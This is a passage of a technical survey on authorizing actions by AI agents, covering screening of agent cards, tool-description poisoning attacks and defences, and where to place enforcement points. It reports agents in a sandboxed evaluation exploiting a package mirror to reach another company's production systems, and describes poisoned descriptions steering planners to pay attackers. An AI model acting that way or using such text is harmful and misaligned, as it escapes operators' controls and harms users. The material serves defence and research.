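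The researchers gave nine LLMs the same screening prompt and compared their verdicts with these labels. Because 28 suspicious or malicious cards are too few to measure each type of attack, they also built two artificial test sets. For the first, they made ten altered copies of each of 60 of the benign cards, one for every attack in the table, and kept the originals as controls. For the second, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 adversarial cards from scratch. In the artificial sets, an LLM got credit for a malicious card only if it rated the card malicious, but it got credit for a suspicious card if it rated the card suspicious or malicious.

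The table gives the results for the judges alone, without the fixed rules. The card counts in the second and third columns follow from the percentages in the study.

| LLM judge | Real untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Real benign cards flagged (of 282) | Injected attacks caught (of 600) | Unaltered controls flagged (of 60) | Synthetic attacks caught (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
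| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

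GPT-5.5 did best overall. Its 1.7% false-positive rate on the controls is one card out of 60, so its 5.0% rate on the larger set of real cards better indicates how often it would hold up an honest agent. Its recall on real cards, the share of untrusted ones it caught, was 89.3%, but with only 28 such cards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 98%.

A judge that flags nearly every card will easily catch all the untrusted ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught all 28, but they also flagged almost half of the benign cards, so a company that followed their verdicts would reject many benign agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised only two false alarms but missed five untrusted cards.

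A good result on one set of cards doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 real untrusted cards but only about a third of the injected attacks. The stricter scoring explains only part of the drop, because the model still caught just 40% of the injected cards labelled suspicious, where either adverse rating counted. The type of attack also matters. On synthetic cards with ranking manipulation, recall ranged from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo.

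All the judges screened a fixed set of cards. A real attacker could test a card against a similar judge, rewrite it until it passed, and then publish it on a new domain at little cost. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work, so the 97.0% figure is probably optimistic for a determined attacker.

### What the three missed cards could do

Suppose a company screens all 310 cards with GPT-5.5 and admits every agent whose card the model classifies as benign. It admits 271 agents, and the annotators considered all but three of their cards benign. It holds back the other 39, 25 of them correctly, and a person could review all 39 cards in an afternoon. Untrusted cards make up 9.0% of the full set and 1.1% of those admitted.

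This is a worthwhile gain for a few seconds of computing per card. The orchestrator's model never receives the 25 cards that the judge caught, so they can't influence its choice of agent or its tool calls. Screening also removes exaggerated claims and out-of-place skills, so the model chooses from a better list. A failed signature check or a malicious rating is a good reason to keep an agent out.

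The three missed cards are most dangerous if admitting an agent also permits it to receive whatever data it requests. Suppose one belongs to the booking agent. The orchestrator sends it the route and dates, and the agent replies that it needs the passenger's name, a passport number and payment details. Because the agent is on the approved list, the orchestrator sends them. The same happens to every other user whose task reaches that agent, until somebody notices and removes it. One wrong verdict therefore permits any number of disclosures, including types of data nobody considered when the judge read the card.

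If admission only makes an agent eligible for work, the same error does less harm. The booking agent can still win the task, learn where and when the user wants to travel, and return a false fare. Its card can still steer the orchestrator's model towards a harmful call. But the authorizer can refuse to release the payment card, or ask the user first, whatever rating the agent's card received.

The count of three missed cards measures errors in reading cards, not the number of hostile servers among the admitted agents. That number could be lower, since the annotators rated 27 of the 28 untrusted cards merely suspicious and some may belong to honest companies with boastful marketing. It could also be higher, since any of the 268 agents with benign cards could have a dishonest operator.

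### Harmless cards and hostile servers

Better judges would miss fewer cards, but they could not detect behaviour that the text gives no sign of. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a benign card may misbehave once it starts work, as the cloaked agent did in Li and colleagues' tests. They suggest monitoring agents after admission.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the same problem in MCP, using the example of a rug pull. A registry and an approval step check only static information, such as the tool's description and declared interface. A tool can pass both, behave well until a certain date or until some condition is met, and then turn malicious. The host is the first component that could detect the change. Repeating the original checks every day would not help if the card and the tool definition stayed the same.

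The booking agent could sell genuine tickets for a month and then start asking customers for a passport scan halfway through a booking. Its card would be unchanged, so the signature would still verify, the hash would match the one on file, and the judge would have no new text to read. The request would arrive as an ordinary message within a task, and the orchestrator would have to decide whether to send the scan.

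## Choosing what the decision may depend on

When the booking agent asks for a passport scan halfway through a task, an authorizer could consult the agent's card, its message explaining why it needs the scan, the user's original request and the operator's rules. The agent's publisher wrote the card and the message, so a designer has to choose which inputs the authorizer may use before writing any rules for it.

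### Metadata independence

Four things could affect the decision. The action *a* is the exact call or message, with its destination and every value in it. The policy *P* is the set of rules that the user and operator have adopted. The trusted state *S* holds facts that only the user, the operator or their own software can write, such as recorded grants and money already spent. The remote metadata *m* includes cards and tool descriptions. An authorizer *D* has metadata independence if

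*D*(*a*, *P*, *S*, *m*) = *D*(*a*, *P*, *S*, *m′*)

for every *a*, *P* and *S*, and for any metadata *m* and *m′*. In words, rewriting the card never changes the answer for the same action. The simplest way to get this property is to build an authorizer that never receives *m*.

The formula is a synthesis for cards and tool descriptions, not an established definition. The closest published statement concerns the results that tools return. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) considers a model that reads a validated record together with free text that an attacker may have written. The gate reads only the record and the proposed action, so the text cannot affect its decision on a given action. The text can still change which action the model proposes, and the paper reports a residual of 0.31 from such wrong selections.

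Security researchers call the general idea noninterference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) explains that it is a property of pairs of runs, and that a monitor watching one run cannot enforce it. A log of sensible decisions therefore doesn't show that an authorizer ignores the card. Testing this requires changing the card, holding everything else fixed and comparing the decisions.

This property limits the harm a false card can do. Let *A*(*P*, *S*) be the set of actions that the authorizer allows. Since this set does not depend on *m*, a publisher can influence which allowed actions the model proposes but cannot add an action to the set. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes the same distinction between inducing an action and having the authority to execute it.

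This limit is only as strict as the policy. If *P* lets the orchestrator pay any admitted agent, a metadata-independent authorizer will still allow payments that a false card attracts to its author. Permitted actions can also add up to something the user would have refused. In the running example of *Local Allow, Global Deny*, an assistant reads a calendar, proposes meeting times and sends the proposal, and each step can pass its own check.

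The property also fails if remote text can change *S*. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) requires every variable that authorizes an action to be a trusted fact, and gives the example of a flag recording that the user has confirmed a recipient. If a retrieved email can set that flag, an attacker can forge the confirmation, and even a strict rule will then allow the payment. A confirmation dialog has a similar weakness if it describes the recipient in the words of the recipient's own card, because the user's answer then depends on *m* even though the authorizer's rules don't.

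### Letting metadata make a decision stricter

Ignoring metadata completely also throws away honest warnings. If an unknown server marks one of its own tools as destructive, asking the user first is sensible whether or not the warning is accurate. A narrowing-only rule permits this use. Rank the three answers from strictest to most permissive, so that deny < ask < allow, and let *D*₀(*a*, *P*, *S*) be the answer without any metadata. The rule requires

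*D*(*a*, *P*, *S*, *m*) ≤ *D*₀(*a*, *P*, *S*)

for any *m*. In code, the authorizer computes *D*₀ first, then returns whichever is stricter, *D*₀ or the answer that the metadata suggests.

This formula is also a synthesis. The nearest result is a theorem about agent Skills, which are packages of instructions, files and tools that an agent loads when needed. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call the property "metadata non-authority" and prove it under stated assumptions, including that every protected effect passes through their monitor. They treat a Skill's self-description as untrusted, and even an authenticated signature does not authorize an effect on its own.

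Other designs apply the same principle to different inputs. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a call must pass both a classifier, which judges whether it fits the user's request, and a fixed policy. A compromised classifier therefore can't authorize a call that the policy denies, but it may fail to block one that the policy allows. *APPA* (2026) labels data, and each new value can maintain or reduce the agent's permissions but never expand them.

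Under a narrowing-only rule, a hostile server can cause refusals. A publisher that labels its own harmless tool as dangerous mostly loses business. The greater risk is that one publisher's text affects decisions about another. For example, a publisher could falsely claim in its card that a competitor's payment tool is unsafe. If the authorizer then blocks that tool, the orchestrator may turn to the publisher that made the claim. The authorizer can prevent this by applying each publisher's warnings only to actions that involve that publisher. Unnecessary warnings also increase the number of confirmation dialogs.

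A dishonest publisher will simply leave the warning out. *D*₀ therefore has to be safe enough without it.

### Trusted facts and claims

How far an authorization decision can rely on an input depends on who can set that input. *AgentCap* (2026) treats policy and labels as configuration that the deployer supplies, not as facts that the model infers. *Agenra* (2026) similarly lists what the application must provide, including the effects of each tool, the classification of sources and the way approvals are issued. It also warns that a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote, so a tool's output shouldn't be treated as fact just because the tool is trusted.

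| Input | Who sets it | Standing | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and contents of the proposed call | Model proposes; runtime records | Fact about what would be sent, not about what the user wants | Compare with policy and grants |
| User's request and confirmations | User, through an authenticated channel | Fact | Create or limit a grant |
| Rules and spending limits | User or operator | Fact | Decide |
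| Effects recorded for a tool | Operator | Fact, if the operator got it right | Decide |
| Origin of each value in a call | Runtime | Fact, if tracking is complete | Decide whether the value may be used |
| Domain or key that authentication verified | Other party, checked by the client | Fact about identity only | Look up the operator's record |
| Agent's name, description, skills and provider | Remote publisher | Claim | Help the model choose; tighten |
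| Tool's name, schema and annotations | Server's author | Claim | Form a valid call; tighten |
| Address, scopes and login server | Remote publisher | Claim | Compare with approved values |
| Reasons given in a remote agent's message | Remote agent | Claim | Show to the user as a claim |

The first row is easy to misread. The authorizer can trust its record that the model proposed paying a particular account, but the record doesn't show where the account number came from or whether the user wanted to pay it.

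The operator can turn a claim into a fact by checking it and storing the result. The authorizer should read the stored value, not the live card, because the publisher can change the card after the check.

### Claims that look like configuration

Some claims are easy to overlook because ordinary software reads them. One is the address in an agent's card, which a policy relies on even if it names only "the booking agent" as the recipient. Screening catches some misdirected addresses, but not reliably. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested altered versions of real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 93% of attacks on addresses and Mistral Nemo caught 53%. The client can instead compare the address it is about to contact with one the operator approved, which requires no judgement about text.

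A card can also list the OAuth scopes (the permissions attached to an access token) that the agent or one of its skills requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes scopes as limits on what a caller may request from the receiving agent. But if the user's client requests every scope on the card, the card's publisher determines how much authority the token carries. The authorizer should treat the listed scopes as a request and compare them with what the task needs, for example when a booking agent asks for permission to read the user's mailbox.

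The login server is a third case. *MCP authorization patterns*, a page by AuthZed, which sells authorization software, explains that MCP clients must find the authorization server through metadata that the resource publishes. A hostile resource can therefore send the client to any login page it chooses. MCP also requires each token to name the resource it is meant for, and a server must reject tokens made for other resources. This rule limits where a stolen token works, but it doesn't show that the user should have logged in at the page the resource chose.

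Tool names can also mislead policy authors. A rule that allows every tool whose name begins with "get" would allow even a tool that deletes files if the server's author gave it such a name. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) says tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may use the same name, and the page warns against using the name a server reports for itself to tell servers apart. A rule should therefore identify a tool by the identifier that the operator assigned to its server, together with the tool's name and an approved version of its definition. Otherwise, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, admitting a server implicitly admits every tool it lists, including tools it adds later.

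Even a schema can affect who sees the data. MCP's July 2026 specification lets a server mark an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, where intermediaries on the network can read it. The specification tells developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way, but a careless or hostile developer could still do so. The authorizer should check the request the client will actually send, including its headers.

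### The booking decision under two cards

Suppose the unknown booking agent could publish either of two cards. In the first, it claims only that it finds and books flights. In the second, it also claims that the seller is an accredited partner, that customers always pay in advance and that the user's consent covers payment details. The address, certificate and server are the same in both cases.

The user and operator have adopted three rules. The orchestrator may send a route and dates to any admitted agent. It may send a passenger's name once the user has confirmed the recipient. It may send payment details only if the user has approved the seller and a maximum price.

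| Proposed message | Relevant trusted facts | Plain card | Boastful card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and dates | Operator admitted the agent | Allow | Allow |
| Passenger's name | User hasn't confirmed the recipient | Ask | Ask |
| Payment details | No approved seller or price | Deny | Deny |
| Payment details for a $412 fare | User approved this seller, up to $450 | Allow | Allow |

The last two columns match in every row, but the two bookings may still go differently. After reading the boastful card, the model might propose sending the payment details in its first message. The authorizer would deny that, and the model would have to start with a fare request, as it might have done at once after reading the plain card. The boastful card wastes some of the user's time, or perhaps leads the model to pass over a better seller, but it does not expose the user's payment card number.

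The $412 payment goes ahead because the user approved the seller and the price. Metadata independence ensures that the permission came from the user, but it won't protect the user if the seller turns out to be dishonest.

A small change to the third rule would undo all this. Suppose the operator permits payment to "accredited travel sellers" and the software reads the card to decide who is accredited. The card that claims accreditation now gets an allow where the plain one gets a deny. A reviewer who reads only the policy would see nothing wrong. Accreditation can be a good condition for payment, but the authorizer has to look it up in a register that the seller doesn't control.

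With a narrowing-only rule, the card could still make the authorizer more cautious. For example, if the card listed fares as non-refundable, the authorizer could ask again before the $412 payment. But a card listing fares as refundable could not remove a confirmation that the policy already required.

### The dispute over MCP annotations

MCP's developers argued about the same problem when they added annotations to tool definitions, as the Model Context Protocol blog recounted in March 2026. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the annotations would be useful if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

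As a compromise, the March 2025 specification treated every annotation as a hint that was untrusted by default. This kept useful information in the protocol, but it left the developers of each client to decide the hardest question, how much weight to give the annotations.

The 2026 post partly answers that question with a test of whether a proposed annotation is useful without trust. A title passes because the worst outcome is a bad label on the screen, but a read-only hint from an unknown server fails because a client would use it to skip a confirmation, which only makes sense if the hint is true. According to the post, if a proposal's value depends on an annotation being true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open at the time, including one on trust and sensitivity from developers at GitHub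 and OpenAI. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol site still listed a broad proposal for annotations as a draft.

The same post supports feeding annotations into policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules. A company that runs its own MCP servers knows who wrote the annotations and can correct them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that metadata for in-house tools can probably be trusted, while tools from an open market need further safeguards, such as approved vendors or certified labels.

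Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar* shows how this works in a commercial product. Cedar is a language for writing access rules. One of Stacklok's example policies allows calls to any tool that its server labels read-only and denies all other tool calls. Administrators don't have to name each permitted tool, and the policy automatically covers tools with that label that the company adds later. The labels come from the server's tool list, so the calling client can't alter them.

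Changing one hint turns a denial into permission, so the policy is neither metadata-independent nor narrowing-only. Stacklok acknowledges that a dishonest server could claim to be read-only and still write to disk. It checks where the servers in its own registry come from and is extending that process to compare annotations with source code. An operator without such a check can keep most of the convenience by reviewing a tool's hints once, storing them with the approved version, and having the policy engine read the stored values. New tools would then have to wait for review, which is the delay Stacklok's design tries to avoid, but a server could no longer grant itself access by changing a hint.

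### What an authorizer has to believe about a tool

Any authorizer has to rely on some information about what a tool does. For example, it can't enforce a rule against deleting files unless it can identify which calls delete files. But that information doesn't have to come from the tool's publisher.

The authorizer often needs only the message and its destination to judge a disclosure to a remote agent. Sending a passport number to an address discloses the number to whoever controls that address, whatever the remote agent does next. The authorizer needs to know more about the recipient when the message is a request for action, such as a cancellation.

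An operator can keep its own list of each tool's effects, which is usually manageable work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a median of eight tools per server across 195 working servers, although one server had 300. The list can be wrong, and *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that wrong labels can lead to wrong decisions, but an operator's mistakes are at least not designed to favour an attacker.

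For tools that nobody has reviewed, the authorizer can assume the worst. MCP's defaults do this by treating a tool without annotations as able to change things, potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with outside systems. In the random draw, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations, so a client that followed the defaults strictly would ask the user about more than half of them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a larger survey, found that only 26.0% of 98,291 tools had none, but one publisher supplied a large share of the annotated tools. According to the survey, a filled-in field also doesn't mean that anyone thought about the value. Pessimistic defaults have no effect unless the host acts on them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) makes this point about annotations, which protect a user only if the host prompts because of them.

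A more ambitious approach is to write a new description from the tool's code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages. It first finds the code that a call to the tool can reach and removes the rest. It then deletes comments, shortens long names and filters out promotional words before an LLM describes the code. Finally, an agent runs tasks that test the description, and the system removes false statements.

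The evaluation covered 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the full generated ones, so replacing the publisher's text did not make the tools harder to use. Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.013 and took 26 seconds. In seven published poisoning cases, none of the malicious or biased wording reached the new description.

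Ye and colleagues also let an attacker rename functions and variables to make a tool look better. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They emphasize that the attack did not improve over time. An attacker could still keep the best version from any round, although with only 12 tools the highest figure may be partly luck.

TrustDesc needs a tool's source code and assumes that the code isn't overtly malicious. It therefore can't describe the unknown booking agent, whose program runs on someone else's machine. Its tests also measured tool choice and task success, not access decisions. TrustDesc's output would be good evidence for an operator filling in an effect list, provided the tool in use runs the same code that TrustDesc analyzed.

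Sandboxes and network limits restrict what a tool can do, instead of relying on beliefs about what it will do. An operator can give a supposedly read-only tool a database account that can't write, or block its connections to the internet. Those restrictions hold even if the tool's annotations are false. This works for tools the operator runs, and gateway products apply some of the same limits to traffic. A sandbox on the user's side can't control what a remote agent does with data it has already received, so the equivalent restriction for the booking agent is to withhold the data.

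### When descriptions help to write the policy

A defence can check every call and still depend on metadata if its policy comes from tool descriptions. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They used GPT-4o as the planner, the model that chooses each tool call, on 97 tasks with 76 tools.

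The researchers poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing ones the agent rarely used. The added text told the planner to call another, more sensitive tool first, in order to send money to the attacker, forward emails, post messages to a leakage channel or reserve a hotel for the attacker.

Two of the five existing defences, Progent and DRIFT, use a built-in component to generate a security policy that restricts an agent's tool calls. Shi and colleagues added further text to the poisoned descriptions to mislead these policy generators. The table shows the results for Progent and DRIFT alongside those for Tool-Guard, the defence Shi and colleagues propose. Each pair gives the rate without the defence, then with it. The undefended rates differ between rows, so the fairest comparison is within a row.

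| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3% → 19.6% | 80.4% → 76.3% | 44.3% → 64.9% |
| Removing irrelevant tools | 42.3% → 10.3% | 78.4% → 69.1% | 48.5% → 55.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% → 43.3% | 76.3% → 85.6% | 50.5% → 57.7% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% → 24.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% | 54.6% → 44.3% |
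| Progent | 32.0% → 19.6% | 73.2% → 43.3% | 48.5% → 13.4% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |

DRIFT gave no measurable protection. The increase from 20.6% to 24.7% is four tasks out of 97 and may be chance. Progent stopped some attacks, but 75% still succeeded in the travel tasks. With no attack present, it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 73.2% to 43.3%, so some of its apparent security may come from blocking ordinary work.

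These results fit the idea that poisoned text weakened the policies, but they don't prove it. Shi and colleagues report no run in which the planner saw the poisoned descriptions but the policy generator did not. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the successful attacks would have been blocked by a policy generated without the poisoned text.

Tool-Guard checks each proposed call before it runs. It uses one LLM check to judge whether the call fits the user's task and the steps so far, and another to judge whether the arguments come from the user's request or earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard puts the requested tool on a separate list. The planner then runs once for each list, given only that list's tool descriptions. For example, if a balance-checking tool's poisoned description causes the planner to propose a transfer, Tool-Guard moves the transfer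 tool to the other list, where the poisoned description can no longer affect its use, but the agent can still make a transfer that the user wants.

Tool-Guard's checks stop most attacks, and its separate lists help the agent complete more tasks. With the checks alone, the attack success rate was 2.1%, the same as for the full system, but the agent completed only 26.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% for the full system. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. Attackers who knew how Tool-Guard worked succeeded at most 2.1% of the time with that model, compared with an attack success rate of 15.5% without the defense.

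Shi and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to keeping poisoned descriptions away from both checks. However, their published prompt for the first check gives the model the description of the tool under review and has it judge whether that description fits the task. This probably made little difference in the main tests, because the attackers had poisoned other tools and left the money-transfer tool's description intact. The attack rate also stayed in the low single digits when the researchers poisoned frequently used tools and added a look-alike transfer tool. But a publisher whose own tool is under review writes part of the evidence for allowing it, so Tool-Guard isn't metadata-independent.

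The check on arguments has a related weakness, because it treats a recipient or account number as legitimate if it appeared in an earlier tool result. If the booking agent replied to a fare request with an account number, a payment to that account could pass. The judge in *ToolFence* (2026) receives a label for each value that identifies its source as the user, a named tool or the model. Under the judge's instructions, untrusted content never authorizes a new target, although the user can ask the agent to look a value up.

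An LLM can still help with cases that fixed rules don't settle. *Kairos* (2026) sends such cases to a model that compares them with the user's task, and acknowledges that attackers can target this model because it reads untrusted content. If the model refuses every case, the system permits only what the fixed rules allow. The risk is that it will approve calls those rules don't allow. Under a rule that lets the model only narrow permissions, it could refuse a call or send it to the user, but not approve it.

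A policy generator needs a similar limit. It can work from the user's request and the operator's effect list, and finish before the orchestrator reads any cards. Zhu and Wang use this order for Skills. They set the maximum a grant can permit before they discover which files and services a Skill depends on, so nothing found later can raise that maximum.

Hidden dependencies are easier to find if the designer writes down every input. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls the full set of current inputs that can affect a decision the "authorization basis". For Tool-Guard, that list would have to include the prompts of both checks and everything the software inserts into them. It would also show the tool's description and identify the tool's publisher as the author.

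## Placing the check where every call and message passes

An authorizer that ignores the booking agent's card cannot protect the payment details if the orchestrator can send them without consulting the authorizer. The authorizer's decision takes effect only at an enforcement point, a place in the system that can stop the action. Every route by which a call or message can leave the orchestrator needs an enforcement point, and one authorizer can serve several of them.

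Instructions to the model don't count as an enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to rank its operator's rules above outside text reduces bad proposals. But compliance is still only probable, and it leaves no record of a policy decision.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, compared stating a duty in the prompt with enforcing it in software. They used agreements that govern data sharing between companies and can require, for example, that a company anonymize data before release. When only the prompt stated the duty, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software applied the duty to each tool call and its result, protected fields reached the model in none of 105 cases, probably because an instruction can't keep data out of a model's context once a tool has returned it. Lee and Lee also cite a test of an MCP proxy, a program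 that relays calls between client and server. With the rules only in the prompt, the rate of unauthorized calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and hiding the forbidden tools from the agent reduced it to zero.

Hiding some tools from an agent doesn't limit what it can put in a call to a permitted one. Surapani and colleagues describe hiding tools as one of three common half-measures. The others are approving a broad tool before the work begins, when nobody knows which calls will follow, and logging calls after they have run.

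### Four positions for the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six placements. Five fit the four positions in the table, and the sixth, a sandbox, works best in support of the others.

| Position | What it sees | What bypasses it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own loop | User's request, plan and proposed call | A misled model, or code that calls tools outside the loop | The user, while the model isn't misled |
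| Client runtime | Recipient, every argument, the task and the user's grants | A second library, or a tool that runs code and opens its own connection | The user and the orchestrator's operator |
| Gateway | Address, request and token; the task only if the client forwards it | Local tools, direct connections, encrypted traffic it can't read | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Service | Caller's credential, requested operation, current state of the resource | Little, for the service's own resources | The service's owner |

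A check in the agent's loop might be a second model that reviews the plan, or a function that the agent's code runs before each call. This kind of check adds little overhead and has the most context, but it is the easiest to bypass because it works only if the agent's code always calls it. If the check is a model reading the same context as the planner, text that misleads the planner can also mislead the check.

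The client runtime is the software that turns the model's output into a real request. It is the natural place for the main check on the user's side because it can compare the exact recipient and contents with what the user has granted. However, a request can bypass this check if the agent has another way to send it. Keysight's demonstration orchestrator, for example, had one tool for sending data and another for running Python code, so a check wrapped around the sending tool would miss a request made by a Python program. Surapani and colleagues add that a check built into one framework covers only that framework.

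A gateway is a separate program on the network between the agent and outside servers. It can apply the same rules to every agent in a company, whatever framework each one uses. To read encrypted messages, it has to accept the client's secure connection itself and open another to the remote agent. It usually doesn't receive the user's request, so the client has to pass that on in a form the gateway can verify. Calls to a tool server that runs as a local process may not cross the network, and then the gateway can't check them.

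A sandbox can close some of these side exits by blocking every outgoing connection except the one to the gateway. But it can't replace the gateway's check. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a command that deletes every file but can't determine whether the user authorized an email. Agents can also misuse the connections that a sandbox leaves open. Lee and Lee report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working in an evaluation environment that had no direct internet access but did have a package mirror, an internal source of software. The agents used the mirror to communicate with one another, then exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in it and in another company's systems to reach that company's production infrastructure.

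The service that carries out an action has the firmest control over its own resources, because nobody can change a record in its database without going through it. But it can often identify only the credential used for a request. According to Surapani and colleagues, for example, the permission systems of AWS, Google and Microsoft can restrict which categories of tools or resources an agent may use, but they cannot check which user's task justifies a call or what the agent read just before making it.

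A check closer to the resource has more power to stop an action but less context for judging it than a check closer to the model. Surapani and colleagues follow one denied call from the human instruction to the audit record and show that the outcome changes with the position of the enforcement point. Whether the payment message to the unknown seller is stopped also depends on where the check sits. A model reviewing the plan might accept the seller's claim that customers always pay in advance. The client runtime would find no grant for this seller and refuse to send the message. A gateway without the user's grants would let the message through because it is well-formed and goes to an admitted address. The seller's own server would accept the card number.

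Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layered checks, each using the information available at its position. For the booking, the client runtime makes the full authorization decision, and the gateway forwards only what the runtime has approved.

### Why the seller's check doesn't protect the buyer

Remote agents also check authorization themselves, as A2A requires. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a guide from an open project that builds identity and discovery software for agents, explains that the server must check authorization on every operation. For instance, a request for a list of tasks returns only the tasks the caller may see. The server must verify access before it runs any query that could reveal whether a task exists.

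An honest seller's check keeps other customers from reading the user's booking, but it does not protect the user from the seller. The seller's server evaluates a message after receiving it, so the seller has a copy of the card number even if the server refuses the message. The seller also writes the rules and runs the software that applies them.

Surapani and colleagues set four conditions for requests between agents. Each request should carry a verifiable caller identity and an intended audience. The permission passed on should narrow at every step. The receiving agent should apply its own policy before accepting the task and before using tools, and the resulting records should be linkable for an audit. A request can meet all four conditions and still contain a passport number that the user never agreed to disclose, so the sending side has to check the content before the message leaves.

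### One decision from proposal to log

Suppose the user has now approved the seller and a maximum price of $450, and the model proposes sending card details to pay a $412 fare. For decisions like this, *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) places a mandatory check between an agent's reasoning and any action with an outside effect, regardless of protocol.

The runtime first captures the proposal by holding the request after the client software has filled in the address, headers and attachments, but before the software opens a connection. Capturing the model's output earlier would miss changes the software makes afterwards.

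Next, the runtime puts the proposal into canonical form, a fixed structure in which equivalent actions look the same. Without this step, a rule against deploying to "production" could miss a call that uses "prod". Fatmi's version has seven fields, shown here with values for the payment.

| Field | Contents | Value for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whoever the action is for | The user, through this orchestrator |
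| Target | System affected | The seller's server |
| Operation | Verb from a fixed vocabulary | Send message |
| Resource | Object affected | This flight booking |
| Parameters | Arguments in a standard form | Card details, $412, message text |
| Blast radius | How far the effects reach | Outside party, financial |
| Context | Relevant circumstances | The user's booking task |

The structure leaves out the model's explanation for the action, so a persuasive one can't influence the decision. The estimate of how much damage the action could do should come from the operator's records, not from a remote tool's annotations.

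The software then computes a hash of the canonical form to identify the action in permits and logs. In Fatmi's example, three versions of an email request produce the same hash, although their fields are in a different order and one version has an extra space in the body and an extra field with an empty value. This makes rules easier to write, but it creates a risk if the runtime then sends the original request. If the canonicalizer discards an unfamiliar field that contains a passport number, the authorizer would approve a harmless request and the runtime would send one that includes the number. It is safer to build the outgoing request from the canonical form and refuse any field that the canonicalizer doesn't recognize.

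The runtime now resolves the recipient. The model may have written only "the booking agent", so the runtime looks up the operator's record for that agent and compares the approved address with the one in the pending request. Faramesh does this kind of identity lookup as part of canonicalization. When the lookup happens matters less than its source, which must be the operator's record and not the agent's current card.

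The authorizer evaluates the action against the policy and the trusted state. Fatmi advises against any network lookup during the evaluation. Approvals and other outside signals go into the state beforehand, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Avoiding lookups also keeps the authorizer from fetching a live Agent Card mid-decision. The state should include earlier steps so that the authorizer can judge sequences of actions as well as individual ones.

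Faramesh returns permit, defer or deny, which correspond to allow, ask and deny. When a person approves a deferred action, the approval changes the trusted state, and the authorizer evaluates the action again before it can run. A user's approval therefore can't override an operator's rule, such as a ban on payments above $1,000. The action doesn't run if the policy is missing, the authorizer crashes or the decision takes too long.

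Users need enough information to judge an action they are asked to approve. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved, and the sources that influenced the proposal. The user should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the arguments or refuse. In the example, the user has already approved the seller and the price, so the authorizer allows the payment without asking. The runtime sends the payment after confirming that nothing relevant has changed since the decision.

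The authorizer logs every decision, whatever the outcome. Each entry in Faramesh's log holds a sequence number, the hashes of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous entry, so later deletions or alterations are detectable. An operator can use the entries to test how a stricter policy would have treated last month's actions, without repeating them. To do that, the operator has to keep the actions themselves as well as their hashes, and since one of those actions contains a card number, the archive needs as much protection as the card. By design, the log records only what the authorizer decided, so it can't show whether the rest of the system complied.

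The delay is small in Fatmi's own benchmark. On one Apple M1 workstation with 256 policies, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds. A distributed system would add network time.

### Does orchestration count as authorization?

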